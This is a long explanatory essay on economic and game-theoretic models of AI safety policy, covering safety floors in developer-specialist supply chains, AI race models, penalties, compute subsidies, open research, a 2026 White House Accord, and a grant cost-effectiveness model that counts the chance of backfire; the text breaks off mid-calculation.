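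The regulator moves first and announces minimum levels of safety, or floors. The developer then builds a model with safety β₀, at a cost of *c*₀β₀². The specialist adapts it and raises its safety to β₁, at a cost of *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)². In the simplest version, safety is the product's only attribute and customers pay *r* for each unit of it. The developer gets a fixed share δ of the revenue and the specialist gets the rest:

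Developer's profit: δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²

Specialist's profit: (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

If either company refuses to take part, neither earns anything.

Without a floor, the specialist adds safety until another unit would cost more than its share of the extra revenue. It therefore adds (1 − δ)*r*/(2*c*₁), whatever the developer has done. The developer makes the same kind of calculation and invests δ*r*/(2*c*₀), so the finished product has:

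Unregulated safety = δ*r*/(2*c*₀) + (1 − δ)*r*/(2*c*₁)

If the specialist has to meet a floor θ and the developer invests nothing, the specialist must supply all of θ itself. It will do so as long as its share of the revenue covers the cost. The developer then saves its entire safety budget and still collects its share of the revenue from a product with safety θ.

### How strict the floor is

Suppose *r* is 4, the companies split the revenue evenly, and both cost coefficients are 1. Without a floor, each company contributes one unit of safety and earns a profit of 3. With a floor, a developer that invests nothing earns 2θ, which is more than 3 if θ is above 1.5.

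| Floor on the specialist | Developer invests | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 2.10 | 2.2 | 4.39 | 0 |

A floor below 1.5 changes nothing, a floor between 1.5 and 2 lowers safety, and a floor above 2 raises it. Safety falls most, by a quarter, when the floor is just above 1.5. With a floor above 2, the specialist would lose money if it had to supply all the safety, so the developer invests just enough to keep the specialist in the market. With a floor above 8, the developer could not make a profit either, and nobody would build the product.

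Laufer and colleagues prove that some safety floor for the specialist lowers safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer's share is larger, because the developer then invests more voluntarily and saves more by stopping. In the example, floors between 1.8 and 2 lower safety if the developer gets 20 percent of the revenue, and floors between about 1.2 and 2 do so if it gets 80 percent.

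To know whether a floor will help, the regulator must know how safe the product would be without it, which depends on how much customers pay for safety. Suppose she sets the floor at 2.2. If *r* is 4, unregulated safety is 2 and the floor raises it to 2.2. If *r* is 5, unregulated safety is 2.5 and the floor lowers it to 2.2. If *r* is 6, unregulated safety is 3 and the floor has no effect, because the developer earns more by continuing to invest. A regulator who tested only 4 and 6 would miss the harm at 5, whereas in the licensing diagram, a policy that did no harm at two values of a probability did no harm at any value between them.

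### Floors on both companies

In the example, an extra unit of safety brings in 4, but the company that pays for it receives only 2. Both companies therefore invest less in safety than would be best for them jointly. A law that binds both can correct this.

| Rule | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Floor of 4 on the specialist | 4 | 6.63 | 0 |
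| Floor of 2 on the developer | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Floor of 2 on the developer and 4 on the specialist | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With both floors, safety doubles and each company's profit rises by a third. The companies could not get this result by promising each other to invest more, because the specialist would do better by breaking its promise once the developer had invested, and the developer would expect this. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, floors slightly above what the two companies would have done anyway can raise both companies' profits. This may be one reason some companies ask for regulation. The public is not a player in the model, so the proof does not show that the public benefits.

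A floor on the developer alone never lowers safety in this model, because the specialist adds as much as before. But floors on both can backfire if the developer's is too low. In the example, with a floor of 1.6 on the specialist, a floor of 0.2 on the developer leaves final safety at 1.6, while a floor of 0.5 restores it to 2. Requiring the developer to keep up the safety it would provide without regulation would always prevent backfiring, and would add nothing to the developer's costs.

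A strict floor in one industry can also make products in other industries less safe. Suppose the developer sells to two specialists like the one in the example, one in medicine and one in law. It earns revenue from both, so without regulation it invests 2 and both products reach a safety of 3. A floor of 3.2 for medicine alone raises the medical product's safety to 3.2. But the developer no longer gains from making the medical product safer, so it cuts its investment to 1, and the legal product's safety falls from 3 to 2.

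### Adding performance

In the full model, both companies also invest in performance. The March 2025 version of the paper gives an example with one developer and three specialists. A floor of 1.2 on the specialists makes two of the three products less safe and lowers total safety. A floor of 0.8 on the developer alone makes all three slightly safer. With both floors, the products keep this improvement and the least safe one improves further. In the corresponding example in the June revision, a floor on the specialists alone makes all three products less safe.

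Laufer and colleagues also solved the game for 105,651 pairs of floors in a simple case with one specialist, equal costs and an even split of revenue. Safety fell when the specialist's floor was just below the unregulated level and the developer's floor was low. In another 49,686 simulated games, the revenue share varied, and the companies agreed on it after learning the floors. Laufer and colleagues tried three bargaining rules, which maximised the sum of the two profits, their product, or the smaller profit. Some floors still lowered safety under each rule.

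The June revision proves that a harmful floor exists if, for each company:

*c*αβ < the smallest of √(*c*αα*c*ββ), *c*αα*r*β/*r*α and *c*ββ*r*α/*r*β

Here α is performance and β is safety. The terms *c*αα and *c*ββ are the costs of improving each separately, *c*αβ measures how much improving one raises the cost of improving the other, and *r*α and *r*β are the revenues from each. The condition ensures that both companies would invest in both attributes without regulation. This matters because a floor cannot lower safety if the market produces none. The theorem shows only that a harmful floor exists, so it gives little indication of how likely a legislature is to choose one.

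### Prices that respond to safety

In a different model of the same supply chain, a minimum safety standard does not backfire. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one developer that sells access to several competing firms. Accidents cost the firms money, and both they and the developer can make accidents rarer by collecting more safety data. A minimum standard for the firms has no effect if they already meet it. If they don't, it never lowers the developer's safety investment and may raise it. Tsoy thinks that Laufer and colleagues find backfiring because they assume quadratic costs and do not directly model competition and bargaining.

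The timing of the bargaining is probably the most important difference. In the simulations by Laufer and colleagues, the companies agree on how to split the revenue before either invests. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests first and then negotiates a fee with each firm. If it has built a less safe model, the firms have more work to do and will pay less.

Suppose that, in the worked example, the specialist receives all the revenue and, once the developer has invested, pays it half of what remains after the specialist's own costs. Unregulated safety is then 3, of which the developer supplies 1. The developer receives a fee of 4 and makes a profit of 3. With a floor of 2.6, a developer that invested nothing would receive a fee of only 1.82, so it keeps investing. No floor up to 3 lowers safety, even though the costs are still quadratic. Before imposing a floor on specialists, a regulator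 should therefore find out whether developers earn less when their models are less safe.

Tsoy's result covers errors such as toxic output and bad advice, not catastrophes, and assumes perfect enforcement. It also allows for a minimum standard so strict that firms stop using the model or the developer leaves the market.

### Liability, reputation and knowledge

In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the developer pays nothing when the product causes harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that a party with no liability tends to invest too little in safety, and that current product-liability rules are hard to apply to the maker of a defective AI model.

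*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply, which may be more than one company.

A developer that is liable for damages may still leave safety to the specialist. Suppose that in the original example, each extra unit of safety in the finished product reduces the damages the developer expects to pay by 1. Without a floor, safety then rises from 2 to 2.5, but any floor between 1.75 and 2.5 lowers it. A floor of 2.2, which raised safety when the developer had no liability, now lowers it.

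Liability works better if it depends on the developer's own conduct. With a floor of 1.6 and no liability, the developer gains only 0.2 if it stops investing. If it expected to lose more than that in damages or reputation by being careless, it would keep investing. Competition from other developers could also keep it investing if specialists were able to switch to a safer model.

The model also assumes that the specialist can make up for any safety work the developer leaves out. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that no single company in the supply chain fully understands the whole system, and that those who use an AI model may not know about failures discovered earlier in the chain. A specialist might therefore think it had met the legal minimum when safety was still below it. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting an AI model can remove safeguards, but in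 their model the specialist can only add safety.

### Tightening a weak rule

A weak minimum standard might still be worthwhile if it led to a stricter one. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations* considers this possibility and the opposite one, that legislators will feel they have already dealt with the problem, and finds the evidence unclear.

In the example, suppose a legislature adopts a floor of 1.6 and later raises it to 2.2 with probability *p*. Eventual safety averages 1.6 + 0.6*p*, which exceeds the unregulated level of 2 only if *p* is above two thirds. If the legislature might have adopted the strict floor without first adopting the weak one, *p* must be even higher. This calculation also leaves out the harm done while the weak floor is in force.

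### Whom the law binds

The EU AI Act places duties on companies throughout the supply chain, including providers of general-purpose models. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the Act also treats a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system as that system's provider, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to makers of defective components and software. European law is therefore closer to the case with floors on both companies than to the one with a floor on the specialist alone. Whether the law avoids backfiring depends on how much safety work it requires of developers. The medicine and law example is also relevant, because the Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems do not cover every product built on the same model.

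In the United States, Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, distinguishes the developers of AI systems from deployers, the companies that use them. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* notes that laws passed in California and New York concentrate on large developers, who must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A duty to publish does not set a minimum level of safety work, since a developer could comply while doing less. But it could make a cut in that work easier to notice, and so more damaging to the developer's reputation. A licence for frontier models, as in one of the bills before Congress, would bind the developer directly and would not backfire in this way, though it could still help a less careful rival.

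In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer repeats the warning about rules for downstream companies, arguing that a product could end up no safer even though the regulated company is doing more. His argument comes from the model, not from observing developers. He and his colleagues chose a theoretical approach because they thought testing every way of assigning duties in practice would be prohibitively difficult. A direct test would compare developers' safety work before and after a rule took effect for their customers. It would also need to measure the safety of the finished products, since a developer could do less safety work without making the products less safe.

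## Models of competition between AI developers

Laufer and colleagues studied two companies that build one product together, but companies at the frontier of AI mostly compete, and a developer can respond to a policy by racing harder. Models of these races give conflicting results about whether several popular policies help or harm, including audits that reveal rivals' progress to each other, cheaper safety methods, penalties for recklessness and open research.

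### Transparency about rivals' progress

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.

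Suppose there are two teams whose capabilities are public. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The rival could overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, but would gain from this only if *s* − Δ exceeded (1 − *e*)*s*, the value to the rival of letting the leader win. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the rival a reason to overtake is therefore Δ/*e*, which is almost zero when the teams are close. If neither team knows either team's capability, they can't tell when the race is close, and both choose μ/(2*e*) or 1, whichever is lower.

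Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information makes a disaster more likely. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) describe knowing too much about a rival's progress as an information hazard. But a real developer already knows a good deal about its own systems, so it would mainly learn about its rivals from a transparency rule. In the model, a team that knows only its own capability *c* chooses *c*/(1 + *e*). The table applies these formulas to two teams.

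| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (μ) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Public knowledge of capabilities leads to more risk than complete ignorance in every row. But compared with each team knowing only its own capability, public knowledge makes no difference in the first row, lowers the risk by 14 points in the second and raises it by 8 in the third. Whether a transparency rule raises or lowers risk therefore depends on how much the teams dislike losing to each other and how much their capabilities vary. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) describe a later model in which public knowledge of capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where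 cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

Teams in these models choose their safety level once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate *g*, slower than the rate of 1 at which a firm advances at full speed. The firms are safe while both stay at or below the threshold. If either firm goes above it, both face a hazard that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

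The firms can race, or they can *pace* by advancing together along the threshold. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the outcome depends on how that hazard compares with two cutoffs. If it is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), pacing cannot last, because either firm would do better to race even if its rival raced too. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, mutual racing cannot last, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. Between the cutoffs, each firm does best by matching the other, so both racing and pacing are stable.

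Fudenberg and Koh then assume that firms see each other's models only after a delay, so a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. The table gives the longest delay at which pacing can hold, using their formula and values from one of their illustrations: α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. With these values, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing can hold (in the model's units of time) |
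|---|---|
| 0.4 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | any |

Transparency matters only in the middle rows, where shortening the delay makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual racing is an equilibrium too. At 0.4 the firms race even if they can see everything, and at 1.1 they can pace whatever the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. Armstrong and colleagues' result is a reason for caution if developers are close together and have already committed to a final sprint. If they still have time to respond to each other, Fudenberg and Koh's model seems the better guide. The effect also depends on what the evaluator reveals. News that a rival has kept to an agreed pace supports restraint, but news that the rival is only slightly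 behind may weaken it.

### Cheaper safety

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes the safety-performance tradeoff model, which it credits to Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and three colleagues. It introduces the model with a hypothetical case in which researchers find a cheap way to make most AI systems safer and share it with every company, but a few years later the systems in use are as risky as before. In the model, developers compete on performance, and higher performance makes a system harder to keep safe. A company that can reach its old level of safety more cheaply may therefore put some of the savings into performance, which is called *risk compensation*.

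Compensation usually removes only part of the benefit. If risk is proportional to performance, and a breakthrough cuts the risk per unit of performance by 20 percent, total risk rises only if developers raise performance by more than 25 percent. A company already at the limit of what is technically possible has little room to do that. Modeling Cooperation accepts that a breakthrough might also raise this limit, but expects companies at the limit to compensate less than companies far from it.

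The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for risk compensation in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He argued that Americans drove less carefully in safer cars, and that extra pedestrian deaths offset the lives saved inside the cars. But a later study, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003), found that the laws saved lives, with no significant sign of more reckless driving. Traffic is an imperfect guide to AI, however, because drivers suffer much of the harm from their own crashes and are not usually racing for a prize.

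Gan models three competing labs in the same takeoff scenario as the earlier calculations about a pause, and finds that the labs offset part of the benefit of more productive safety research by speeding up. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs respond by raising the share of compute they use for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent.

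In Fudenberg and Koh's model, better safeguards can either raise or lower the risk of disaster. In the example above, two firms that face a hazard of 0.6 can pace along the threshold with no risk. If better safeguards cut the hazard to 0.4, pacing breaks down, both firms race, and a disaster becomes almost certain in the long run. But if the firms were already racing at 0.6, the same safeguards would make the race less dangerous. Whether the safeguards help or harm depends on which of two stable outcomes the firms were in, and neither the hazard nor any other number in the model determines that.

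Making a given system less dangerous can encourage a race in this model, but raising the capability that society can safely handle makes pacing easier to sustain. If that threshold rose at 0.65 instead of 0.5, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.35, and pacing would be possible again at a hazard of 0.4.

### Cheaper computing power

A government could also change the price of compute, for example by taxing it or subsidising it. Jensen and colleagues study developers who buy compute and divide it between safety and performance:

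Performance = constant × (compute for performance)^*b*

Odds of avoiding a disaster = constant × (compute for safety)^*a* ÷ performance^θ

The exponents *a* and *b* measure how quickly more compute improves safety and performance, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a developer doubles the compute it uses for both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(*a* − θ*b*). For identical developers, cheaper compute therefore raises the risk if θ exceeds *a*/*b*, and lowers it if θ is smaller.

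Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.5, which makes the break-even value of θ 1, and a developer has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. Doubling both kinds of compute raises this chance to 11.7 percent if θ is 1.5 and lowers it to 8.5 percent if θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that performance follows a scaling law of this form, but much less evidence about safety. A government therefore has little basis for judging whether θ is above or below the break-even value.

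Subsidising a single developer can go from harmful to helpful as the subsidy grows. Unless θ is low, a small subsidy makes a disaster more likely, because the developer spends much of it on competing. A very large subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the other developers can no longer keep up and the subsidised one can concentrate on safety.

In a model by Jensen and colleagues, a government subsidy to the most safety-conscious developer typically reduces the risk if that developer is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often increases it if the developer is only somewhat more so. They call a developer safety-conscious if it believes that safety is expensive to achieve. These results are numerical, and the model assumes that no developer can leave the race, so they may not hold if a large subsidy would drive rivals out.

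### Penalties for unsafe development

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, use an evolutionary model, in which developers copy whatever has worked well for others. Developers race in pairs. An unsafe developer works *k* times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability *p*. When the prize is close and worth far more than any income along the way, the payoffs per unit of time, as shares of the prize, are roughly:

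| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − *p*)*k* | (1 − *p*)*k*/2 |

When *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*k*, developers are better off if all of them are safe than if none are. But safe behaviour spreads only if it does better than unsafe behaviour against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires *p* to exceed 1 − 1/(3*k*). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these cutoffs are 33 and 78 percent. The next table shows what happens if a penalty makes every developer safe.

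| Chance that an unsafe developer fails | Behaviour that spreads without a penalty | Average payoff without a penalty | Average payoff with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | unsafe | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 50% | unsafe | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| 85% | safe | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The penalty does harm in the first row, helps in the second and changes nothing in the third. In the second row, the penalty would have to take more than 56 percent of an unsafe developer's winnings for safe behaviour to spread.

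The harm in the first row is lost progress for the developers, not extra danger. In this model, a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it. Counting the damage to everyone else would lower the 33 percent cutoff, perhaps by a lot, so the case against penalties is weak for catastrophic risks. According to Jensen and colleagues, Han's later work finds that penalties and rewards for safe development can both reduce risk, but only penalties can over-regulate and hold back useful innovation. That work leaves out international competition, so a penalty that drove development abroad would not appear in it as a harm.

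### More developers

Gan examines how much of the speed of an AI race comes from competition. In the model, three labs each choose what share of their compute to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. The earlier a lab arrives, the better its chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan compares this race with a rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint value.

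| | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan took the figures for the race as inputs, mainly from the AI Futures Project's example, and fitted the strength of the contest to match them. The figures for the common rule are the model's results, and they depend on the assumption that safety research works well. If safety research achieved nothing, labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

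The gap is so large because a lab counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds and ignores the prize that its rivals lose. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month removes at least 0.083 of cumulative hazard, whereas under the common rule a reduction of 0.0025 is enough.

If the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same, adding labs makes each of them race harder, because each lab then takes into account a smaller fraction of that hazard. In the model, two labs spend 11 percent of their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four labs, the share of compute rises to 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 81 percent.

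If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of hazard, a fourth lab can make the others slow down. Each lab still counts all the hazard it counted before, but its share of the prize is smaller. In Gan's formula, the hazard reduction a lab requires before accepting another month of delay falls from 0.083 to 0.080. Total risk still rises with the number of labs in all the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because more labs are creating hazard. A regulator who judged a merger or a new entrant by each lab's speed could therefore be wrong about whether it raises or lowers risk.

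Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If a lab slows down only a little, it is uncertain whether its rivals will slow down too or speed up. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's other value, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's main scenario sets the prize at exactly three times that value, so a slight change in either direction determines how rivals respond.

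### Open research

In Gan's model, labs slow to the pace of the common rule if they all publish every capability finding immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so speed no longer helps a lab win the prize. Each lab's research also advances all labs together, so each bears the full hazard that its research adds.

This result holds only if labs publish everything immediately. A lab that published three months late would keep a lead of up to three months, enough to improve its odds against a rival by about a quarter. Labs that kept some research private would therefore regain a reason to race. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, which publication could help. A foreign lab that used the findings without slowing down could reverse the result, much as the careless rival did in the licensing example. The model therefore gives little support to the partial openness that companies practise,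 such as releasing older models while keeping the newest methods secret.

Open research differs from transparency about progress because it shows rivals how a lab built its model, which gives them the means to catch up. Announcing how capable the model is gives them a reason to respond. Publishing only safety findings, as the AI Futures Project proposes, does neither directly.

### The White House Accord

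On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check these controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and create an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

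Gan concludes that the policy would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much as before from arriving early, but that it could still lower the risk by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised the share of compute for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent, even though the labs would also raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4.1 percent.

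The first conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that audits affect only safety work. If an auditor's objections could delay a model, the accord would also act as a weak speed limit. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that auditors could also make a slower pace easier to sustain by telling rivals about hidden progress, but the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results.

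Gan's calibration also fails for some plausible inputs. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half of their compute on capability research, and no strength of contest can produce this if any of the following holds:

- The takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months.
- The chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent.
- A 12-month pause at the start leaves the chance of catastrophe above about 49 percent.
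- State hazard, which accrues with time, makes up more than about 79 percent of the danger.

Published estimates are close to these limits. Gan cites forecasts with median takeoff lengths of 9 to 18 months, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent. The model requires an estimate that assumes a full-speed takeoff. The surveys don't assume one, so their figures should be lower. The common rule can still help when the assumed speed doesn't fit. With a nine-month takeoff and the original strength of contest, labs race at the maximum 95 percent, with a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 9.8 percent under the common rule. The scenario's estimate of how fast labs race is therefore more sensitive to these assumptions than its conclusion that they race too fast.

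### Greater danger

It seems natural to expect that developers will slow down if they come to believe that a catastrophe would be worse. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they will not. Two developers each decide whether to deploy a powerful AI worth *V*. Deployment costs *I*, and the AI is safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, both developers suffer a loss of *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

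Deploy first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Let the rival deploy: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. A developer prefers to go first whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π, however large *D* is. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", and a worse catastrophe makes it wider.

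A developer that thinks its AI is safer than its rival's is in an even worse position. Suppose that *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and the developer gives its own AI an 80 percent chance of being safe. It will deploy once *V* exceeds 12.5 if it also gives its rival's AI an 80 percent chance, but once *V* exceeds only 6.25 if it gives its rival's AI a 75 percent chance. In the second case, the more the developer fears a catastrophe, the lower the value of *V* at which it will deploy.

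The cancellation depends on the rival being certain to deploy if the developer waits. If the rival instead deploys with probability *q*, waiting has an expected loss of only *q*(1 − π)*D*, and the developer deploys first if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*)/π. The table keeps *I* at 10 and π at 0.8 for both developers.

| Cost of catastrophe (*D*) | Deploys above this value if the rival is certain to deploy | If the rival is 90% likely to deploy | If the rival will not deploy |
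|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 15 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 262.5 |

If an AI is worth 30, making the catastrophe ten times worse stops a developer from deploying when it sees a 10 percent chance that its rival will hold back, but has no effect when it is certain the rival will deploy.

Roussel and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about two states. Each state chooses either to race, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause for maximum safety. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. For two equally capable states, their formulas give the value of *C* above which a state should pause.

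| Uncertainty about who will win | Winner's advantage (*W*) | Pause if the rival pauses: *C* above | Pause even if the rival races: *C* above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.1) | 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Moderate (0.2) | 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Low (0.1) | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the second row, both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than 0.8 times the value of winning. Between 0.8 and 2.2, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 2.2, each should pause whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues point to expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes as signs that governments are taking the danger more seriously. But *C* is relative to the value of winning, so a government that grew more worried about AI but also expected more from it might be no closer to pausing.

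The two models differ mainly in what happens to a state that holds back. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses still has a chance of winning safely (18 percent in the first row and 32 percent in the second), because "pausing" slows it down without taking it out of the race. Pausing therefore makes a catastrophe less likely even when the rival races. Tan's result corresponds to the extreme case of this model, in which a state that pauses has no chance of winning. The danger would then be the same whether the state paused or raced, so *C* would cancel out and no catastrophe would be bad enough to make it pause alone.

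Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that racing may make sense for a country whose opponent is certain to race. They think such certainty is implausible, and that a country can influence its opponent's decision through cooperation and perhaps deterrence. This makes the rival's expected response at least as important as the size of the danger for a government that hopes to slow a race by warning of catastrophe. Warnings that would have no effect alone could have one if combined with verified evidence that the rival might hold back.

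## A grant model that includes the chance of doing harm

The race models give funders a reason to worry about their own projects, since a grant for cheaper safety methods could speed up AI development. A cost-effectiveness model that includes only the chance of failure cannot represent this harm, because a chance of failure lowers the expected benefit but never makes it negative. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, released a model in 2023 in which users also enter the probability that a project backfires.

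### Inputs and simulation

The cross-cause cost-effectiveness model covers global health, animal welfare and existential risk. It measures results in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) per $1,000 spent, where one DALY equals a year of healthy life. For a project to reduce existential risk, the user enters the cost, the chance of no effect, the chance that an effect would be good if there is one, how much a success would lower the risk, and how much a backfire would raise it relative to that reduction. The user also enters the risk of extinction in each future period and how fast humanity would spread into space, and can enter a distribution instead of a single number for an uncertain quantity.

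The program then simulates 150,000 possible histories. In each one, it draws a value from every distribution and decides at random whether the project works, does nothing or backfires. A project that works may prevent an extinction, in which case the program adds all the years of life that follow. A project that backfires may cause an extinction, in which case the program subtracts the years of life that would have followed. Most histories count as zero, because no extinction was coming or the project could not stop it. The average over all histories is the estimated expected value.

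Rethink Priorities simulates separate outcomes because donors who dislike risk need to know how often a project achieves nothing or does harm, as well as its average effect. A modeller who needed only the average could multiply the benefits and harms by their probabilities.

### When the expected value changes sign

The model includes a template for a very large AI safety project costing at least $8 billion. Its original settings give the project a 97.3 percent chance of no effect. If there is an effect, it has a 70 percent chance of being good, and a bad effect raises the risk of extinction by 30 percent as much as a good one would lower it. With the good effect counted as 1, the expected value is:

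0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.027 × 0.61 = 0.016

The chance of having any effect scales the result but cannot change its sign, which depends only on the bracket. If the chance of a good effect stays at 70 percent, the expected value reaches zero when harm is about 2.3 times the benefit. The break-even chance of a good effect depends on how large the harm is:

| Size of harm relative to benefit | Break-even chance that an effect is good |
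|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2.3 | 70% |
| 5 | 83% |

On the template's settings, the project has a wide margin. Much of that margin comes from assuming that harm is only 30 percent as large as the benefit. The model also gives good and bad effects distributions of the same shape, which leaves out projects whose rare failures are enormous. Suppose bad effects are usually a tenth of the size of good ones, but one in twenty is fifty times the size. The average harm is then 2.6 times the benefit, and the project does more harm than good in expectation.

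One of the model's developers later thought it plausible that so much money would be more likely to have some effect, but that the effect would be less likely to be good. Raising the chance of an effect would not change the sign of the project's expected effect, but lowering the chance that the effect is good would bring the project closer to break-even.

The estimate's sign can also change between simulations with identical inputs. By default, the model stops counting after a thousand years. When Rethink Priorities allowed a longer future, the average of 150,000 runs swung between positive and negative from one simulation to the next, and took billions of runs to settle. This happens because a few runs with very long futures and fast expansion into space can outweigh all the others. If a single run dominates the average, the project looks harmful whenever that run is a backfire. With the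 template's settings, this would happen about 11 percent of the time, because successes change whether humanity survives about eight times as often as backfires do.

Running more simulations fixes this problem, but the model still assumes that its inputs are independent. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity expands quickly, their expected value could be hugely negative. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one future in ten is a thousand times as valuable as each of the others. An effect is good 20 percent of the time in that future and about 76 percent in the others, so the overall chance of a good effect is still 70 percent. If an ordinary future is worth 1, the expected value of an effect is −3.4, compared with +61.5 if the inputs were independent. A user who checked only the 70 percent figure would see no difference between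 the two cases.

### Risk aversion

A project with a positive expected value can still have a negative value for a risk-averse donor. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* distinguishes several kinds of risk aversion. Donors with *difference-making risk aversion* dislike the chance that their own money will achieve nothing or do harm. Others most want to avoid the worst states of the world, whoever causes them. Donors may also dislike *ambiguity*, or doubt about the probabilities themselves.

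The AI template shows how difference-making risk aversion works. Let a success be worth 1,000 units and a backfire cost 300. The chance of success is 0.0189 and the chance of a backfire is 0.0081. One simple way to give extra weight to the worse outcomes is to raise probabilities to a power *k*:

Risk-weighted value = 0.0189^*k* × 1,000 − (1 − 0.9919^*k*) × 300

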